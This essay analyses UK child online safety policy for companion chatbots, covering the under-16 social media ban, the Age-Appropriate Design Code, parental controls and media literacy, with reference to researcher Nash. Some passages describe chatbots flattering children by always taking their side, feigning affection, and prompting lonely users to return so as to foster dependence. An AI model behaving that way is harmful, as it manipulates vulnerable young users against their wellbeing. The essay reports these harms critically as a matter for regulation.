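Section 214A, introduced by the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers require particular internet services to keep out children below a certain age or restrict features for them, for example through curfews or time limits. The power doesn't depend on anything illegal happening, so it suits companion chatbots better. But it works mainly by limiting access, and Nash most wants governments to weigh the downsides of that kind of protection. A separate provision lets ministers change the age (currently 13) at which children can consent to the use of their data, and set different ages for different services, which could include chatbots.

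### The June plan and the change of government

On 15 June 2026, what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), which set out how the government meant to use these powers. Following Australia's model, the government would ban under-16s from platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, but not from messaging services such as WhatsApp. It would also block livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on a wider range of services, including games, and switch these features off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds.

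Under the plan, "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or role-play with users, would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. Under-18s could still use other chatbots, but those would have to restrict similar intimate features for them. It won't always be easy to tell which uses to restrict, because a chatbot can be affectionate, and a teenager can grow attached to it, without anything sexual or romantic taking place.

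The plan lost its sponsors a month later, in July, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and broke up the technology department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved online safety to DCMS, and AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government. One department now writes the chatbot rules that protect children while another promotes the wider use of AI, and they could well disagree about how strict those rules should be.

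The new government nevertheless kept the June plan. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, repeats the social media ban and the timetable, with the first regulations due by the end of the year and the changes taking effect in spring 2027. The culture secretary, whose department was now responsible for online safety, went further. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, Nandy (2026) promised a law requiring major technology companies to build protections against nude images into children's devices. She said that voluntary commitments from Apple and Google were a step in the right direction but didn't match the scale of the problem. Such protections might stop a boy from sharing a fake nude from his own phone, but they wouldn't stop an adult from making one on a laptop.

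In December the government began turning some of this into law. On 7 December it announced that the ban on under-16s holding social media accounts would start on 26 May 2027 (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). It planned to lay the regulations before Parliament on 8 December, the day DCMS opened a seven-week consultation on how to use section 216A. The consultation seeks views on which AI services the Act should cover and what it should require of them. Its scope includes image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

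Ofcom has been tightening its rules for services that the Act already covers. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to adopt measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November it set out stronger measures against child sexual abuse material, and DCMS published *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), which contains the draft changes to both sets of codes.

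| Measure | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Illegal-content duties for user-to-user and search services | In force since March 2025 |
| Age checks for pornography | In force since July 2025 |
| Ofcom's November changes to its codes | Drafts submitted to the Secretary of State on 16 November |
| Illegal-content duties for more chatbots | Power passed in April; consultation closes 26 January 2027; regulations due in 2027 |
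| Ban on social media accounts for under-16s | Regulations due before Parliament on 8 December; start date of 26 May 2027 |
| Minimum age of 18 for romantic chatbots | Announced in June; not in force |
| Protections against nude images on children's devices | Promised in September; needs a new Act |

Even if ministers carry out all of this, a companion app that presents itself as a friend would have to prevent illegal replies and avoid romance with under-18s, but could otherwise operate much as it does now. The consultation concerns illegal content, so it wouldn't by itself require the app's maker to protect children from legal but harmful material, as social media companies must. Ministers could use section 214A to set an age limit for such apps or restrict some of their features. They would then have to decide whether to bar a 15-year-old from the app or require its maker to change how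 the app behaves.

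## The safeguards Nash argues for: design, age limits, parental controls and education

Nash prefers changing social media platforms to banning children from them. In June 2026 she wrote that instead of "punishing and excluding our youth", the country should demand that platforms comply fully with existing laws, and give teenagers inspiring content and an excellent digital education. She hasn't explained what this would mean for chatbots, so the chatbot examples below are based on her arguments but are not her own.

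### Design

Online safety rules used to deal mostly with content, and mainly required companies to find and remove harmful posts. Systems-based regulation also holds companies responsible for their design choices and business models. In 2024 Nash called this a "step-change" and saw it in both the Online Safety Act and the Age-Appropriate Design Code. She liked that it makes companies answer for their own decisions rather than their users'. For example, a video app might show a 13-year-old one dieting video after another. Each video may be harmless by itself, but the company built the system that selects them and can change it.

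The Code works through data protection law and has 15 standards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described the approach to ministers in May 2026, in its *Information Commissioner's response to 'Growing up in the online world'*. A company should assess the risks from its use of children's data, then design the service to reduce them. It should give children strong privacy by default and avoid using their data in ways that damage their wellbeing. Where an official body has called for more research into a possible harm, the company should err on the side of caution.

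The Code can cover chatbots that the Online Safety Act misses, because its scope doesn't depend on whether users see one another's posts or whether the chatbot searches the web. According to the ICO's *Services covered by this code*, it applies to most online services that under-18s are more likely than not to use, including connected toys and services that are free to the user. A companion app that asks children about their day collects their personal data and would normally be covered. However, the Code excludes services that specifically offer children online counselling, so a chatbot sold as a counsellor for teenagers might be exempt, while one sold as a general wellbeing app would not be.

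The ICO has already used data protection law against a chatbot. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) reports the ICO's provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks that My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, posed to users aged 13 to 17. The ICO closed the case in May 2024, after Snap produced a fuller assessment. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told other companies to deal with such risks before launching their products.

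Still, the Code covers only what a company does with a child's data, and a chatbot can affect a child in other ways. The Code could stop a company from using what a girl confides to work out when she is lonely and message her then. It is much less clear that the Code could stop the chatbot from always taking her side if this results from how the developer trained it rather than from her data.

Some evidence suggests that regulation changes design. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* describes two studies of child safety and privacy changes. The first attributed 128 changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat between 2017 and 2024 to legislation and regulation. Many were default settings, such as private accounts for teenagers. The second analysed 108 changes across 70 platforms, including AI chatbots, between 2024 and 2026. The average was 32 changes per company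 in the first study and about 1.5 per platform in the second. The periods differ in length, but smaller services seem to have changed much less. Neither count shows whether children came to less harm.

The main weakness is enforcement. 5Rights Foundation's *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that the Code could prevent AI services from profiling children and encouraging emotional dependence, but says the ICO hasn't confirmed a single service as fully compliant. The ICO admits that its cases take too long. It fined TikTok in 2023 and was still fighting the appeal in May 2026, when a child who was 13 at the time of the fine was turning 16. In March 2025 it asked TikTok for information about its recommendation system. TikTok appealed against that too, and doesn't have to hand anything over until the appeal ends. The ICO wants appeals against fines to start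 in a higher tribunal, which would save time.

An age limit depends on the same companies, which would have to check ages properly and could also challenge the limit in court. Keeping children out may therefore not be quicker, though a parent could reasonably conclude that it is.

Madeline Reinecke, a psychologist who is also at Oxford, makes the proposal closest to Nash's approach. In the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children*, she recommends restricting features that make AI seem human or keep under-16s engaged, whether or not the chatbot is romantic. A companion app might then have to stop telling a child that it missed her, or messaging her to ask why she hasn't been back.

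### Age limits

Nash has written twice in 2026 about banning under-16s from social media, on 23 January and 16 June. She gives no view on chatbots in either article.

In January, Nash accepted that individual children suffer bullying, harassment and exposure to violent or pornographic material. But she argued that large studies don't support the strongest fears about mental health, and that both teenagers who never use social media and those who use it excessively tend to have worse outcomes. She doubted that removing the apps would bring back an "analogue childhood", because this generation relies on phones for company and self-expression. She expected some children to move to platforms that researchers and regulators know less about, and noted that others would lose friendship networks and things they had made.

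She also thought the ban's popularity showed a failure in existing policy. Britain already requires services to keep the most harmful content away from under-18s, but parents evidently don't trust companies to do it. In her view, a ban may make parents feel more in control without giving them a reason to trust the companies.

Nash became more pessimistic over the year about Australia's ban, which began on 10 December 2025. In January she said that companies seemed to have succeeded in removing under-16s, since they had closed 4.7 million accounts. By June she was citing a March report by the Australian regulator, eSafety, which included a survey of parents suggesting that around 70% of under-age children had kept their accounts. eSafety had also seen no discernible fall in the number of under-16s reporting harm to it, and little change in reports of cyberbullying or intimate image abuse.

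These figures are a poor test of a ban that companies enforce. The most common reason parents gave was that nobody had yet asked their child to prove their age, and a determined regulator can change that. Reports of harm are also an imperfect measure, because a well-publicised ban may lead more families to complain.

The figures also weaken Nash's argument that the ban will cut children off from news, friends and videos, because if most children kept their accounts, most of them haven't lost these things. She treats the loss as a separate problem for children whose accounts close, and cites Australian research showing that they find it much harder to get news. If enforcement improves, the ban could prevent more harm but also take more away from children, and nobody will know how the two compare until that happens.

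Children who get round the ban may be worse off. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media*, Liam Berriman of the University of Sussex expects them to use accounts registered to adults, where they would get less suitable recommendations, and to feel uncomfortable asking for help. Some will move to services that aren't banned. Australian 14-year-olds quoted in LifeLab's *Online World Call for Evidence submitted responses* pointed out that Australia's ban didn't cover Discord, a chat service where strangers can contact them.

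Doctors argue more urgently for action. Sam Jones of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health told the Science Media Centre that paediatricians were seeing growing numbers of children with mental, physical and emotional harms linked to online activity. Jones said that the overall harms of being online outweigh the benefits, but that reforms should reflect how much children's experiences vary. Because doctors mostly see children who have been harmed, their experience is better evidence that serious harm exists than of how common it is.

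Another argument for giving a ban time is that it may affect children who have never had an account differently. Claire Haworth of the University of Bristol, who has doubts about the policy, noted that losing social media at 14 is very different from growing up without it. An eight-year-old whose friends aren't on Instagram either may miss very little. Most of the early evidence concerns teenagers who have just lost access, so it could make a ban look worse than it will turn out to be. Nash briefly allows for this when she writes that, at best, the policy "may gradually shift practice and expectations".

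The research doesn't settle the matter. *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026), a UK government study, interviewed 13- to 17-year-olds who had tried a 15-minute daily limit, a curfew from 9pm to 7am or removing the apps. Participants in all three groups reported benefits, but the study relied on their own accounts and wasn't designed to show cause and effect. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Social Media Bans early lessons from Australia* (2026) says that no high-quality study has tested what happens when healthy under-16s cut down on social media or give it up. The foundation expected a randomised trial of a curfew and a one-hour daily limit to begin soon in Bradford.

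Reinecke calls the planned minimum age of 18 for romantic chatbots "a reasonable step" but says it deals with only a narrow part of the problem. Her teenage co-researchers thought AI romance was unlikely, though potentially harmful. They were more worried about people relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers because they sound expert, and losing skills through habitual use. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Research* (2026), 41% of teenagers felt that people their age relied heavily on AI for emotional support. The age limit for romantic chatbots wouldn't stop a 15-year-old from relying on an ordinary assistant in this way.

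Reinecke also finds it odd to stop 16-year-olds from simulating romance with a chatbot when they can legally consent to sex. But the law already makes this kind of distinction, since a 16-year-old who can consent to sex can't legally pass the age check on a pornography site. The company behind a companion chatbot may also profit from a teenager's attachment to it, which is a reason to treat that attachment differently from a relationship with another teenager.

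Nash's worry about displacement applies to chatbots at least as well as to social media. A boy who can't use a well-known companion app might find a small foreign one with no age check, and he wouldn't need to persuade any friends to move with him. Still, if the checks work, an age limit is easier to defend for companion products than for social media, because a teenager who loses a chatbot doesn't lose a community.

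### Parental controls

Nash's evidence on parental controls comes partly from two studies of internet filters that she conducted with the psychologist Andrew Przybylski. The first, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), used Ofcom interviews from 2015 with 515 British 12- to 15-year-olds and a caregiver for each. It compared homes with and without a broadband filter on seven bad experiences, such as impersonation or seeing something frightening.

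They expected filters to help but found no convincing evidence that filters did. For some outcomes, the data were up to 12 times more likely if filters made no difference than if they worked as predicted. For others, the evidence barely favoured either view. Zawya (2017) reported that 17% of teenagers with filters had a bad experience, compared with 22% of those without, though these figures look too high for a study that counted only 71 teenagers with bad experiences. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

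The second study, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), was much larger. Przybylski and Nash first analysed 13,176 pairs of children and caregivers from a 2010 European survey. About 23.2% of the children without filters had seen some form of sexual material online in the past year, compared with 16.5% of those with filters. Given this difference of 6.7 percentage points, roughly 15 households would need a filter to keep one more child from seeing such material. For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 to 77. The researchers had wanted it to be fewer than ten households.

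They then surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their caregivers, having registered their analysis plan in advance. About 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their home had a filter. Among those with filters, 14% had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% of those without. The filters probably didn't cause this difference, and some parents may have installed them after discovering a problem.

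Przybylski and Nash concluded that filtering had no practically significant protective role, which is debatable for the European data. Filters explained less than 0.5% of the variation between children, but a fall from 23.2% to 16.5% is more than a quarter, and some parents would use a free filter for that. However, the filters may not have caused the fall. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use one as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds saw far less sexual material anyway. Both papers call for randomised trials, which would deal with this problem.

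Filters can also block information children need, such as on sexual health or gender identity, and neither study measured how often this happened. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography*, Nash hoped the results would make people rethink how effective new technologies should be "before they are rolled out to the population". It would be sensible to ask the same of chatbot safeguards. The old filters are of little use with chatbots, because they can block a chatbot's website but can't check what it says to a child.

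Her later work with Hertog and Netta Weinstein deals with monitoring. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their seven focus groups, 16- and 17-year-olds generally minded location tracking less than having their online activity monitored, particularly when they and their parents could track one another. Teenagers at private schools reported the most parental controls, but were also more likely to describe using the tools to regulate themselves. Participants from all backgrounds considered trust and conversation more important than technology.

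On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Hertog said that few participants could remember discussing the rules with their parents. One pupil couldn't research cannabis for a school assignment on a school device, so did it on a phone instead. Nash added that many monitoring products are sold with slogans suggesting that using them makes you a better parent. She would like to know whether the products make parents more or less anxious. Focus groups can't show how common any of this is, and younger children might feel differently, but they help explain why a teenager might evade a control that a parent finds reassuring.

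Monitoring can also make it harder for a parent to learn about a serious problem. In the Nuffield Foundation's *The Monitored Generation*, one young person says of parents who spy, "You're not gonna want to talk to them about anything serious." However, some children won't talk to their parents anyway, and a few of them are in danger.

That reply is harder to dismiss when teenagers are talking to chatbots. If a 15-year-old tells one that she has been thinking about killing herself, the company may alert her parents. OpenAI introduced alerts of this kind for ChatGPT in September 2025. Unlike the chatbot, a parent can sit with her, call a doctor and lock up the painkillers. But she may be in despair because her father hits her, or because she is gay and afraid of what her parents will do. Nash had such teenagers in mind when she defended private space on the podcast, though she called parental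 oversight "really problematic" only in some rare cases.

Her argument doesn't rule out such an alert. An alert sent only when a life seems to be at risk takes away far less privacy than a parent reading every conversation. It would take away even less if the girl knew about it beforehand, it didn't include her messages, and she could name an aunt or a school nurse to receive it instead. The ICO similarly advises that parental controls should be transparent, avoid intrusive monitoring and respect the growing autonomy of older children.

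False alarms are the main difficulty. A girl whose essay on *Romeo and Juliet* sets off a call to her parents may take her next private question to a chatbot that doesn't report anything. The company would have to find out how often this happens, and how often an alert gets help to someone who needs it. Given what alerts could prevent, they seem worth trying before that evidence is complete, as long as somebody is collecting it.

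### Education

Nash wants media literacy to be a core part of online safety policy alongside regulation. In 2024 she described what schools offered as "piecemeal, inadequate and poorly resourced" and noted that Ofcom had done more to promote media literacy than the Department for Education. On the podcast she said that Britain was better at teaching technical skills than life skills.

She wants people to understand how the "attention economy", in which companies compete for users' time, can shape their behaviour. In a lesson applying this to chatbots, pupils might discuss why a companion app ends every reply with a question, or why its free messages run out just when a conversation becomes interesting. Pupils could also describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and see whether it agrees with both.

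A class that did this would learn more than the fact that AI makes mistakes. Most of the children in the Swedish experiment already knew that when they chose ChatGPT over a parent. But understanding how a product works may not be enough to help children resist it. Many adults understand why an app sends them notifications and still open it, and a lonely 14-year-old has more reason to. Education would be a weak safeguard by itself, and it would be unfair to make children responsible for resisting a product that a company designed to be hard to leave. Nash avoids much of this objection by also asking for regulation.

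Schools in England have begun to teach about chatbots. Under the Department for Education's revised guidance on relationships, sex and health education, in force since September 2026, secondary schools should cover the risk that chatbots create false intimacy or give harmful advice. In November 2025 the government also announced a new national curriculum with more media literacy, to be taught from September 2028. A child who was 13 at the announcement will have nearly finished compulsory schooling by then. The Oxford Internet Institute reported in November 2025 that Nash's colleague Rebecca Eynon welcomed the curriculum changes and wanted young people to have an active role in AI.

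Parents need help sooner, especially those whose children are too young for such lessons. Nash said on the podcast that parents had the fewest resources and the least support, and in 2024 she hoped that school lessons touching on AI might indirectly reach them. For DSIT's *Parental Media Literacy* (2025), the research company Ipsos held 15 focus groups and ten interviews with parents of children aged 7 to 17. Few of the parents knew the term "media literacy", and they mostly took it to mean practical digital skills rather than critical thinking. A parent with that view could easily set up a talking bear for a six-year-old but never think to ask how its maker earns money from the conversations.
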